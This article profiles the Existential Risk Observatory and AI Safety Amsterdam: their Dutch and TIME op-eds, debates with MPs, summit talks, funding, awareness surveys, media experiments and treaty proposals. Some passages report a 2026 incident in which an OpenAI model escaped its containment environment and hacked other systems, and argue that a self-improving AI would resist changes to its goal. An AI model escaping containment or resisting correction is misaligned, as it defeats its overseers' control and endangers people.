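# The Existential Risk Observatory and AI Safety Amsterdam

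## The Existential Risk Observatory: founding, newspaper campaign and public debates

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. People who study such risks usually include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that the dominant school in the field measures the loss of potential by utilitarian and transhumanist values that most people do not hold.

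AI safety is the research, policy work and teaching meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. One such harm is loss of control, in which no human can stop an AI system from pursuing harmful goals. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, supported this work early on, and much of the history below first appeared on its online forum.

Two groups in Amsterdam work on the dangers of advanced AI. The Existential Risk Observatory (the Observatory) wants more people to know about these dangers, and addresses the public, journalists and politicians with op-eds, debates, surveys and a treaty proposal. AI Safety Amsterdam is a community of students and researchers that runs courses, talks and research groups so that more people can work on AI safety.

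### Founding and theory of change

Otto Barten started the Observatory in May 2021. He holds a bachelor's degree in theoretical physics from Groningen and a master's in sustainable energy technology from Delft, according to London Futurists' 2025 podcast episode *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty*. He worked as an energy engineer and data scientist, and founded and sold a company that worked on smart charging for electric cars, before deciding that existential risks mattered even more than climate change. By November 2020, before he started the Observatory, he was asking on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, whether to postpone AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a broad range of mental tasks) "until we reach safety".

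In August 2021 the Existential Risk Observatory introduced itself to effective altruists and explained how newspaper articles might lower the odds of extinction. It argued that most people have never encountered the concept of existential risk, that the researchers who understand it spend their time on research, and that hardly anyone tells the public. It expected that if more people knew, some would enter the field, donate money or set up new institutes, and that politicians and officials who already knew of the risk would give it higher priority. Barten's team also expected the people involved to become more varied, and a more varied field to respond more robustly.

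Each of those steps is a separate claim about how people behave, and the introduction gave no evidence for the later ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives some reason to doubt the step from knowing to acting. In its message tests with 1,063 respondents, existential risk was the worst theme for mobilising people in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and to children were the best. This result matters more for political priority, which depends on voters caring, than for attracting researchers and donors. A few hundred new researchers or a handful of donors would be a large gain for a small field, and neither requires a mobilised public.

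The founders preferred newspapers to social media because an op-ed leaves room for a careful message, while a social media post may have to be sensational to get attention. They also chose newspapers for their large audience and credibility.

At the start, the group had no outside money. Joep Sauren, an entrepreneur, was treasurer, and Marko van der Wal, who worked at a large Dutch publishing house, was secretary. The team had two researchers, a marketer and a conference organiser, and was looking for an intern and a freelance press officer.

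### The first target

The Observatory aimed for at least a 25% increase by the end of March 2022 in the number of articles in major Dutch news outlets that used the words "existential risk" in a relevant context. In January 2022 it announced that it had succeeded.

Seven articles about existential risk and AI had appeared in Dutch national print media during 2021 without the Observatory's help. The Observatory had added two, one in De Telegraaf, the country's largest newspaper, and one in the Amsterdam paper Het Parool. This was an increase of 29%, above the target of 25%. The base was so small that two op-eds were enough to pass the target, while one would have given an increase of only 14%.

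The 29% figure compares the Observatory's own output with the seven articles by others, not with an earlier year's total, so it would have been the same even if Dutch interest had been falling throughout 2021. It also doesn't measure whether any editor, official or reader thought differently afterwards. The campaign was a fair enough test of whether a new, unknown group could get into the national press, but the Observatory went further and concluded that a small organisation can influence a national debate.

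The Observatory also estimated how many people the op-eds reached. The two newspapers claimed a combined readership of about 1.2 million, equal to some 12% of Dutch people between 20 and 65, with about 540,000 of them reading in print. The Observatory cited research in which 15 to 20% of an op-ed's readers changed their opinion and about half of those changes lasted. If all 1.2 million had read an op-ed, those rates would mean 90,000 to 120,000 lasting changes of opinion, but nobody knows how many did. The Observatory later began using surveys to measure effects on readers directly.

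Better evidence of a changed debate came during 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a daily subject. The Observatory placed two more op-eds in a large Dutch newspaper, one co-written with someone from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The op-eds warned of AGI and asked the government for modest measures such as extra safety research. Then a leading columnist wrote about AI and existential risk, and a journalist planning a long article proposed a public debate and offered his own contacts. The Observatory named neither person, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the op-eds influenced them. It believed op-eds mattered more through a few well-placed people who informed others than through their mass readership. It had also held a drinks evening for journalists, effective altruists and opinion leaders, which it thought had worked very well.

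Before submitting an op-ed, the founders set up a legal entity, a board and a website so that editors would see that the organisation was real. They looked for academics willing to sign as co-authors and hired a freelance publicist with experience in journalism. Together they wrote the piece, approached journalists who had shown an interest in the subject, and submitted it, repeatedly if necessary. One of the first two op-eds carried the name of an academic from a Dutch university, which the Observatory thought had given it weight. The Observatory believed that anyone with motivation and preferably some management experience could do the same in another country, even without a background in AI.

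Alongside the op-eds in that first year, the Observatory ran sponsored social media campaigns that reached about 300,000 people. It used them to promote the print articles and to test whether AI, climate, pandemics or personal impact drew the most interest. On 7 and 8 October 2021 it held an online Existential Risk Conference, which it called the first in Europe, with academics from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Harvard and Groningen, the head of a climate organisation and a campaigner against nuclear weapons.

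### From Dutch papers to TIME

To decide where to expand, the Observatory graded six countries on the need for awareness, judged mainly by economic size and influence on regulation, and on the feasibility of its own people working there. China scored high on need and low on feasibility. The United States scored high on need and medium on feasibility, and became the first foreign target. The Netherlands stayed on the list because the group already had contacts there. For 2022, the Observatory aimed for three articles in leading media in both the United States and the Netherlands, three per country.

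The first piece in the American magazine TIME, "Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever", came out on 27 February 2023. Barten wrote it with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. TIME's *Otto Barten* page lists three more: "An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction" (July 2023), "How to Hit Pause on AI" (May 2024) and "There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem" (November 2024). The day the fourth piece came out, Barten counted about 20 other media items over two years. The group, which had celebrated two Dutch op-eds in 2021, was now averaging about one item a month. Journalists abroad had also begun to approach him. In October 2024, Fleming (2024) interviewed him for *Ban Advanced AI Before it Is Too Late*, published in an Australian journal about work.

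The newspaper campaign has since slowed. TIME has published nothing by Barten after November 2024. In May 2025, the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post published his op-ed *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, which used a truce in the tariff dispute to argue that the two governments could also agree on AI. It is the only newspaper piece from 2025 that Barten shared on the effective altruism forum, where he posts as Otto, and he shared none from January 2026. He never posted his Dutch op-eds there, so he may have published others in the Netherlands.

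His other posts from that period are mostly about research: a treaty paper in March 2025, work on whether defensive AI could hold off hostile AI, and a commentary on how to harden society against an AI takeover. In January 2026 the Observatory and the protest group PauseAI released TakeOverBench, a website that tracks how close AI systems are to being able to take over. Barten has also described a project with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute to bring researchers closer to agreement on how AI might threaten humanity's existence. Later in 2026 the Observatory published a new survey of American awareness. Its stated aim is still to inform the public, but more of its visible work now addresses specialists.

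### Debates with Dutch politicians

The Observatory went on to organise the kind of debate that the journalist had suggested in 2022. It held the first at Pakhuis de Zwijger, an Amsterdam debating centre, and by April 2023 had written up the evening as a model for others in *Organizing a debate with experts and MPs to raise AI xrisk awareness*. The plan was to seat members of parliament next to recognised experts and let the experts influence them. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, gave the main talk by video link and took questions. A five-person panel followed, with two MPs, Queeny Rajkowski of the centre-right VVD, then the largest governing party, and Lammert van Raan of the Party for the Animals. The other panellists were Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, Nandi Robijns of the Interior Ministry and Tim Bakker, a doctoral student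 in AI.

All 320 free seats were taken. The evening cost less than €2,000, mostly for the hall, and required about four weeks of full-time work by two senior people. Both MPs asked for a follow-up meeting, and one proposed "what politics should do" as its subject. A journalist who attended interviewed Russell afterwards for a Dutch newspaper.

The Observatory thought the MPs were open to the issue directly after the debate, but did not expect them to act on it by themselves, since for them it was "just one of fifty issues". It hoped at most for further meetings and some influence on parliamentary questions and motions. Before the debate, Parliament had already passed a motion asking for more research on AI safety.

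Several people in the audience complained that there was little debate because the panellists mostly agreed. The organisers had deliberately left out sceptics, reasoning that the opposing view gets a hearing elsewhere and that a sceptic might make the evening less effective with politicians. This makes sense if the aim is to persuade two MPs, but less so if it is to inform a public debate. An MP who has heard only one side may also change her mind again at the next hearing.

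Connor Leahy, head of the London AI safety company Conjecture, gave the opening talk at the second Amsterdam evening, again by video link. According to Pakhuis de Zwijger's *AI existential risk and what to do about it*, the panel included Brakel, PauseAI founder Joep Meindertsma and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, an MP for the liberal party D66. She had recently filed a motion for more scientific research on AI safety, which parliament had accepted unanimously. The debates were useful in giving such MPs an audience and contact with experts, but no vote or law can be traced to either evening.

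### The AI Summit Talks

From 2023 the Observatory took the same format abroad and linked it to the government summits on AI. The first AI Summit Talks drew over 250 people. The second, co-organised with Conjecture, took place on 31 October 2023 at Wilton Hall, just outside Bletchley Park in England, on the eve of the British government's AI Safety Summit. In *Announcing #AISummitTalks featuring Professor Stuart Russell*, the Observatory complained that society would have no say at a summit with 150 invited guests, and offered its own meeting as a way for the public to take part.

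The final programme, on the event page *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell*, listed talks by Russell and Leahy, followed by a panel with Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute; the investor Jaan Tallinn; Hal Hodson of The Economist; and Ron Roozendaal, a senior official at the Dutch Interior Ministry. The event had 260 places and a livestream. The panel included no one from the trade unions and human rights organisations that had protested their exclusion from the summit.

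The Seoul edition, on 21 May 2024, took place entirely online and lasted ninety minutes. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, gave the keynote. Tegmark, Tallinn and the activist Holly Elmore joined journalists from TIME, The Economist and the Dutch paper NRC on the panel. The Observatory had said in *Announcing the AI Safety Summit Talks with Yoshua Bengio* that Michelle Donelan, the British technology minister, would open the event. Two days after the event, the moderator, Wood (2024), thanked the speakers by name in *A potential goldmine of unanswered questions* but did not mention her, so she may not have taken part.

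Wood also published all 88 questions from the audience, which suggest that an event meant for the wider public had, at least in part, attracted people who were already convinced. Several came from recent graduates who wanted to work in AI safety, or from people with technical schemes of their own. One person objected that Bengio's research programme was too much detail for a general audience, another warned that the field was "merely a talking shop" without a way for theory to reach the companies, and a third asked people to stop interrupting the only woman on the panel.

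For the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, the Observatory booked a lecture hall at the National Conservatory of Arts and Crafts. Bengio spoke again, and the panel for the *AI Safety Debate with prof. Yoshua Bengio* included Tallinn, Billy Perrigo of TIME, Kenneth Cukier of The Economist and Emma Verhoeff of the Dutch Foreign Ministry. The registration page showed 48 people. This seems to have been the last debate in the series.

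Barten wrote in November 2024 that these events "have helped and will help to shape the summits' narratives" towards concern about existential risk. The timing weakens this claim for Bletchley, because Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted a well-known public statement on extinction from AI in a speech on 26 October 2023, five days before the meeting at Wilton Hall. *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* (Van Heezik, 2023), a critical article in the Dutch weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, traces Sunak's interest to a much larger and richer network, in which the Observatory is one small member. The claim fails for Paris, where "discussions of risk were not so much deprioritised as excised", according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence think tank, and participants had to present their work on security threats in hotels around the city. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI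 Safety Winter* likewise describes a summit very different from the two before it. The talks did achieve access, in that an organisation with a handful of staff brought ministry officials and reporters from major publications together with leading safety researchers.

### Money

By 2022 the Observatory had its first outside grant, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises applications and advises donors. SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million that came originally from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Later supporters were the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grant-maker from the effective altruism movement, and the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG), a think tank. Barten called the sums relatively modest.

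In his November 2024 appeal, he told donors that about $35,000 would pay for two pieces in leading media and ten supporting ones, or roughly $2,900 each, though he warned that he could not cleanly separate media work from other work. An event would cost around $20,000, including travel, hotels and working hours. If the Paris event cost that much and only the 48 registered people came, it cost over $400 per person, compared with about €6 per seat in Amsterdam before wages. This comparison understates the value of the Paris event, since recordings reach more people and the guests were more valuable to the cause than an average member of the public.

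According to the same appeal, the Observatory's money would last about five months, until roughly April 2025. Its LinkedIn page listed a staff of two to ten in spring 2025, and it was still publishing and advertising an internship in 2026. It is unclear who has funded it since April 2025 and how much it has in reserve.

On that same page, the Existential Risk Observatory urged funders to judge projects by one "obvious metric", the number of people they convince per dollar that AI could make humanity go extinct. This is a better measure than a count of articles because it at least concerns readers. But it leaves out everything that awareness was supposed to bring about in the 2021 theory, so a project could score very well without producing one researcher, institute or law.

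### The worries about media outreach

Many effective altruists had avoided the press because they feared that journalists would misunderstand them, quote them unfavourably or fit them into a ready-made story. The Observatory's answer was to use op-eds, where the author controls the text. It added that more than 90% of the few dozen mainstream articles it had seen about existential risk did not have these faults.

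In 2021 the Observatory had also listed harms its message might cause: panic, depression, passivity, politicisation, and less attention for other important topics. It said that large newspapers and popular books had covered existential risk before, and that it had looked at the responses on social media and found no significant effects of this kind. This is reassuring about panic, which people tend to express publicly. But readers who become depressed or passive do not usually comment, so the method was unlikely to detect those effects.

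The team took more concrete precautions against information hazards, meaning true information that helps someone do harm. It asked existing research institutes for feedback, imitated the content and style of their publications, and promised to leave out technical details. This seems sufficient for op-eds in favor of regulation or research funding, since they contain little that anyone could misuse.

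The longest-lasting worry is that talk of extinction draws attention away from other topics. Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft, told van Heezik that it distracts from existing harms and gives technology companies a convenient way to avoid regulation. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously but argue that extreme positions, whether hopeful or fearful, undermine effective governance. Van Heezik also notes that Tallinn could profit from public concern because he is an investor in Anthropic, an AI company that markets itself on safety, though van Heezik does not allege a conspiracy. This suspicion does not fit the Observatory well, because the pause it has called for would also bind Anthropic.

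Neither the critics nor the Observatory counted articles to check whether coverage of extinction really pushes out coverage of bias or surveillance. Barten's op-eds do mention nearer dangers. The one in the South China Morning Post covers mass unemployment, inequality and cyberattacks before loss of control. Meindertsma also saw no conflict between the two kinds of concern, but he found out in June 2023 how sensitive the subject was. He had drafted a petition to Dutch politicians that gave existential risk a prominent place, then shifted the emphasis to bias, disinformation and privacy because he would otherwise have found fewer signatories. The digital rights groups Bits of Freedom and Waag Future Lab still refused to sign it.

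## The Observatory's surveys of public awareness

The Observatory began surveying people in December 2022 because readership figures for the first op-eds could not show how many readers had changed their minds. It has since used surveys to track how many Americans think of AI as a possible cause of human extinction and to measure how a single article or video affects the people who see it.

### The awareness series

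For the tracking question, participants list three events they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. The question does not mention AI. The Existential Risk Observatory counts people as aware if they name AI or something close to it. "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" does not. The participants are American adults who speak fluent English and have signed up with Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

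In December 2022, 7% of respondents named AI. By the summer of 2026 the share had risen to 34%, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which the group posted no later than 19 August.

| Survey | Share naming AI | Change since previous survey | Margin of error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 points | ±4.7 |
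| April 2024 | 15% | +3 points | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 points | ±6.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | +10 points | ±7.2 |

The margins assume random samples of 300 people. For shares p₁ and p₂ in two surveys, the margin is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/300 + p₂(1 − p₂)/300), and chance alone would produce a larger difference only about one time in twenty. The rise from 12% to 15% is well within its margin, so awareness may not have grown between April 2023 and April 2024. The rise from 24% to 34% is outside its margin, and the 27-point rise over the whole period is more than four times its margin.

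Barten also thinks the rise has sped up, perhaps to the pace that followed the launch of ChatGPT, though he calls this more speculative. The share grew by about 1.25 points a month in early 2023, by less than half a point a month from then until December 2025, and by about 1.25 points a month after that. But the latest increase has a margin of error of 7 points, so the true recent pace could be anywhere from a third of a point to two points a month, and the low end would mean no acceleration.

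He attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and to what he calls the "rogue AI summer" and the media attention it drew. He probably means incidents like the one Engagious described to the focus groups in its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), in which an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it and hacked others. He does not credit the Observatory's own campaign with the rise. He also warns that the method is rough, that some participants do not take the questions seriously or contradict themselves, and that the 34% is not very meaningful by itself.

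The reports on the early surveys contain two slips. The April 2023 report gives 350 American participants, while later posts give 300. The higher number is probably right for the first two surveys, because 24 out of 350 people is 6.9% and 43 out of 350 is 12.3%, matching the report's shares, while no whole number of people out of 300 makes 6.9%. The difference hardly affects the margins of error. The same report also calls the rise from 6.9% to 12.3% growth of "178 percent", but the growth was 78%, since the second share is 178% of the first.

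### What the question picks up

Readers of the Existential Risk Observatory's post about its December 2025 survey, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, objected that people can know the argument that AI might cause extinction and still leave it out of their answers because three other dangers seem likelier. Barten agreed in principle but doubted that this made much difference, since very few people have three other serious worries about extinction.

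British data suggest that it matters more than he thought. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults almost the same question for the research group Rethink Priorities. About nine in ten gave three different causes. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42%, pandemics with 37% and cosmic events such as asteroids with 25%. People given three lines evidently fill them, whether or not the dangers they name worry them. Elsey and Moss suspected that voters for Reform, a right-wing party, named AI more often than others because fewer of them had used a line on climate change. In the American series, fading memories of the pandemic could therefore raise AI's share even if nobody had learned anything about AI. The Observatory offers its data on request, and the other answers would show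 whether this has happened.

The surveys measure the trend in awareness more reliably than its level. Elsey and Moss weighted their sample by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote, and estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI in the summer of 2024. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* gives the Observatory's figure for Britain and the Netherlands as 19%. A ten-point gap is too large to be due to chance if the Observatory surveyed its usual 300 people. Weighting may explain part of it. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, warned the Observatory in 2023 that Prolific's American volunteers are unusually educated and liberal, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Observatory's posts describe no correction for this. This bias affects comparisons over time less, provided the same kinds of people keep signing up.

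The polling company YouGov got a higher figure in 2023, when it let people choose up to three possible causes of extinction from a list. About 17% chose AI or robots. Elsey and Moss offered two reasons why more people choose AI from a list than name it unprompted. They may never have thought of it but find it plausible once they see it, or they may have thought of it but fear that it sounds silly. If the second is true, part of the American rise comes from people who already knew the idea and are no longer embarrassed by it. The Observatory would presumably welcome that too, since politicians are more likely to discuss a danger that has become respectable.

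Other polling from 2026 shows no general turn against AI during the same months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a randomly sampled panel of about 1,300 American adults. Between February and March and June and July, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%. Both changes could be due to chance. Only opposition to new data centres nearby clearly grew, from 49% to 61%. Annenberg did not ask about extinction, and its interviews ended on 19 July, so it may have missed the effect of later news. Still, if one in ten Americans had newly begun to think of AI as a likely cause of extinction, general pessimism would probably have risen at least slightly. Either the new awareness is shallow,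 or it is concentrated among people who already disliked AI, or opinion has changed more among Prolific's volunteers than in the country as a whole.

### Two experiments with articles and videos

Alexia Georgiadis ran the Observatory's first media experiment in December 2022. Participants answered the extinction question and estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century. They then read one article or watched one video and answered both questions again. Georgiadis tested ten items with 50 people each. American participants saw one of seven English items, which included a warning by Elon Musk, a video by the YouTube star PewDiePie and a 500-word explainer from Vox. Dutch participants read one of three newspaper articles, two from Trouw and one from AD.

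In *Paper Summary* (2023), Barten, writing as Otto, reported that awareness rose in 40% of participants on average, with 26% for the weakest item and 64% for the strongest. The mean estimate of the probability of extinction by AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles, and women were more affected than men. Support for military involvement in AI did not grow, which matters because a frightened public might have wanted its own military to develop AI first.

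The Observatory's "conversion rate" is the share of people who newly connect AI with human extinction after one article or video. The rate in this experiment was somewhat below 40%, because Georgiadis also counted people who had already named AI beforehand and then moved it higher on their list. Elsey and Moss report that 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch named AI at the start, about 8% of all participants, so the conversion rate was between 32% and 40%. Only 150 participants were Dutch, so the difference between the two countries could be due to chance.

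A CNN video about Stephen Hawking's fears did especially well, and readers of the summary disagreed about why. One credited Hawking's reputation. Another pointed out that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had done no better than the rest, and that most of the CNN video was an interview with the documentary maker James Barrat, who speaks very well. Neither explanation can be tested with a single clip and 50 viewers.

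In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the survey with seven new items and 350 Americans. Awareness rose in 52% of those who read an article from The Economist, 48% of those who saw items from CNN, CNBC and TIME, and about 30% of those who saw an article or a video from Fox News. More than 80% of participants had some trust in the first four outlets, compared with 55% and 62% for Fox. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade more people. This may be true of Prolific's mostly liberal volunteers, but regular Fox viewers would surely have answered differently about both trust and persuasion.

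The results for two TIME articles are also evidence against the explanation based on trust. "The Only Way to Deal With the Threat From AI? Shut It Down" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, raised the mean estimate of extinction by 11 points. The article by Barten and Yampolskiy in the same magazine raised it by about 4 points, tying with the Fox article for the smallest increase. Both TIME articles raised concern by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The Observatory deserves some credit for publishing a result that was unflattering to Barten, its founder.

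The follow-up also measured support for a pause of at least six months in training systems more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. In a second post, the Existential Risk Observatory reported that the share of participants who thought AI laboratories should pause rose from 24% before seeing an item to 39% afterwards. Support for a government-imposed pause, if the laboratories did not act quickly, rose from 22% to 35%. The post gives the number of participants as 300 but again lists seven items with 50 participants each, so the total was probably 350.

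The Observatory described a majority as wanting a pause or at least considering one, which was true only with the "maybe" answers included. With them, support rose from 61% to 73% for a pause by laboratories and from 56% to 69% for one by the government. Including "maybe" answers probably also explains why PauseAI's page credits the Observatory with finding that American support for a government-mandated pause had grown from 56% to 66%. The 56% matches "yes" and "maybe" together in April 2023, when the firm "yes" was 22%. PauseAI also lists a poll by the Sentience Institute in which 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

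Support for a pause by laboratories was highest, at 54%, after the CNN and CNBC items. In both, an expert argued explicitly for a pause, so participants were partly repeating a recommendation they had just heard. The share answering "yes" fell after one Fox item.

### Weaknesses of the experiments

Neither experiment had a control group that answered the same questions before and after reading an unrelated article. Participants who have just read that AI could kill everyone and then see the extinction question again can easily guess what the researcher is studying. Some will name AI because it is fresh in their minds or seems to be the expected answer. The result for the Fox video hints at how large this effect might be. The video showed the White House responding to concerns about AI and came from an outlet that many participants distrusted, but it still "raised awareness" in about 30% of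 participants.

The scoring made this worse, because Georgiadis recorded no effect if someone named AI the first time but not the second. People often answer the same open question differently on two occasions, so counting every rise and ignoring every fall makes random changes look like success. Vasco Grilo, a reader, raised the same problem about the probability estimates. Barten replied that the full paper also compared mean estimates, which do include falls, and admitted that the method section should have made this clearer. His reply is fair for the estimates, and their rise from 13.5% to 20.3% is better evidence that participants' answers really shifted. The 40% figure is still unreliable because it ignores falls.

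With 50 people per item, the margin of error on each percentage is about 14 points. The gap between 26% and 64% is too large to be explained by chance, but most of the differences in ranking between them could be due to chance. In the follow-up, The Economist led CNN by two people.

Experiments with better designs have found smaller effects. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, comparing people shown news headlines with a control group shown none. They also recruited through Prolific, but balanced their samples for ideology and gender. In two of the experiments, people who had seen headlines about extinction rated AI's capability of causing such a catastrophe 0.25 to 0.28 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5. That is 6 or 7% of the scale, roughly half the 13% rise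 in concern after the TIME articles. The comparison is loose because headlines are shorter than articles and the questions were different.

Opposing arguments may shrink the effect further. Katja Grace's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024) describes an informal survey by the research group AI Impacts. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, the average estimate of the risk rose by only 1.3% when people saw the arguments alone, and when they also saw counterarguments, more people lowered their estimate than raised it. The Observatory never tested its articles alongside a rebuttal, although newspaper readers are likely to come across one.

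A live event did somewhat better. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people at Harvard before and after a talk by Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a conversation in which Kestin put counterarguments to him. The mean estimate of the risk rose from about 51% to 57%. It rose by 12 points among people who had heard little about the subject, while none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them. This study had no control group either, and the audience had chosen to come. But if newcomers are the easiest to persuade, the Observatory's conversion rate should fall as awareness grows, and each new convert will cost more.

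The Observatory did not measure how long the effects last. Barten's 2023 summary mentioned unnamed "previous research" in which about half of such effects persisted. The figure matches the research on op-eds that the Observatory had used to estimate the effect of its first two articles. It may not apply to the surveys, because an opinion on a researcher's question is easier to keep than a habit of thinking of AI unprompted. Asking the same participants again a month later would have shown whether it does, and the April 2023 report called for studies over a longer period.

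### Whether extinction messages work

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* makes the fullest case against leading with extinction. It argues that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives, but concedes that it has no direct evidence of these mechanisms at work with AI. In its message test, Americans repeatedly saw four of 18 messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

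This method ranks messages against each other. A message about extinction could rank below one about jobs every time and still persuade many people who read it alone, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone signed a petition. The result therefore does not contradict the Observatory's experiments. The paper is harder to reconcile with the awareness series. In November 2025 the paper reported no strong evidence of growing public concern about extinction, but a month later the Observatory measured a nine-point rise in awareness since April 2024. Perhaps more people now think of AI when asked about extinction, but few care enough to act. Barten himself wrote in December 2025 that a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely.

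What people hear about solutions also seems to affect their support for policies. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants, in which fear and a credible message raised people's perception of the risk. Telling people that regulation would work seemed even more important to their support for it than frightening them. This fits the April 2023 results, in which the two items that proposed a pause produced the most support for one.

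In the LessWrong discussion of *Paper Summary*, some readers disliked counting frightened people as a success. One did not want to measure outreach by how many people had "a new nightmare to stress them out", and another suggested asking whether people would fund research to make AI safer. Barten thought some distress was unavoidable. A talk about existential risk had caused him stress years earlier, but he had never regretted hearing it, and he believed that people have a right to know. His ethical argument is reasonable, but the second reader's question would have been a better measure, because funding safety research is closer to what the Observatory wants people to support.

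The evidence is more favourable to the Observatory on the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent drop in concern about bias, misinformation or job losses among people who had read about extinction. One experiment suggested that these readers thought present harms would be less serious, but the next, larger experiment did not reproduce the result. Every group considered present harms more likely than extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts these findings as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they do not show whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Critics such as Dobbe worried mainly about the effect on regulation, which surveys of newspaper readers cannot measure.

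Campaigners may be able to talk about both current problems and future catastrophe. In July and August 2026 Engagious tested messages on separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on a dial while listening. The story that worked with all four groups began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to the escaped OpenAI model, and then to future catastrophe. Barten's op-ed in the South China Morning Post had followed much the same order a year earlier.

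## From an AI pause to a Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Observatory has changed its advice to governments twice. In February 2023 it recommended more research. By July 2023 it was calling for an immediate pause in training AI systems above some level of capability or computation. Since November 2024 it has argued for a treaty under which countries would halt unsafe training only once AI comes too close to loss of control.

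### From more research to a pause

In February 2023, Barten and Yampolskiy (2023) argued in *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever* that an AI able to do AI research could keep improving itself, and that nobody knew how to change such a system's goal once it had one. The system would probably resist, because a new goal would keep it from achieving the old one. They asked for more researchers to join the roughly 100 then working on the problem, and for urgent study of technical safety and international regulation.

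Five months later, Barten and Meindertsma wanted governments to ban the training of any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4. Regulators would judge this from the computation used in training and adjust the limit as algorithms became more efficient. The United States and Britain, home to the leading laboratories, could start at short notice, and other countries could join by treaty at the British summit that autumn. Riskier training could resume only after researchers had decisively solved alignment, the problem of making AI act on human values, and found a way to combine the values of people who disagree. Nobody has ever managed the second, so a pause on these terms could have lasted indefinitely.

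In August 2023 Otto Barten gave a more basic reason to put regulation before alignment. Building a safe AI does not stop someone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky had once suggested a "pivotal act", in which the first aligned superintelligence would prevent all others, for instance by melting the world's AI chips, but no leading laboratory seemed to be planning anything like that. Governments would therefore need rules to keep dangerous AI away from careless or malicious people even if alignment succeeded. Barten reasoned that the same rules could keep it away from everyone, including the leading laboratories, and that humanity could then survive without ever solving alignment.

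A total ban only works if governments can keep everyone away from dangerous AI for as long as necessary. It would also have fewer supporters than a system of approved laboratories, since those laboratories and their governments would have an interest in policing everyone else.

By May 2024 the proposed pause had become conditional. In *How to Hit Pause on AI Before It's Too Late*, Barten wrote that governments must force laboratories to stop when AI reaches "near-takeover levels". Until then, he wanted licences, model evaluations, tracking of AI hardware and an international agency.

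### Three objections to relying on alignment

In a November 2024 TIME article, Barten gave three reasons not to count on alignment: research on it had progressed much more slowly than AI itself, nobody had settled whose values a superintelligence should follow, and one friendly AI would not necessarily stop other people's unfriendly ones.

The slow progress would stop being a reason to wait if the research caught up. The dispute over values matters less to the risk of extinction than Barten suggested, because nearly everyone wants AI not to kill them. It matters more to the danger he had described in May 2024, that a handful of politicians or executives would decide what an unstoppable AI does.

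The point about other people's AI is the hardest to answer. In 2023, a reader suggested that an aligned AI could help detect and prevent dangerous ones. Barten replied that only a state could lawfully stop people from building AI, so this would still be a form of regulation. He accepted that defensive AI might instead protect humanity from hostile AI that already existed, but he expected the hostile AI to win.

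### How the treaty would work

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty builds on "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended in the journal Science earlier in 2024. In such a commitment, a developer or government promises what it will do if tests find a particular dangerous capability. Under the treaty, countries including at least the United States and China would promise to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control.

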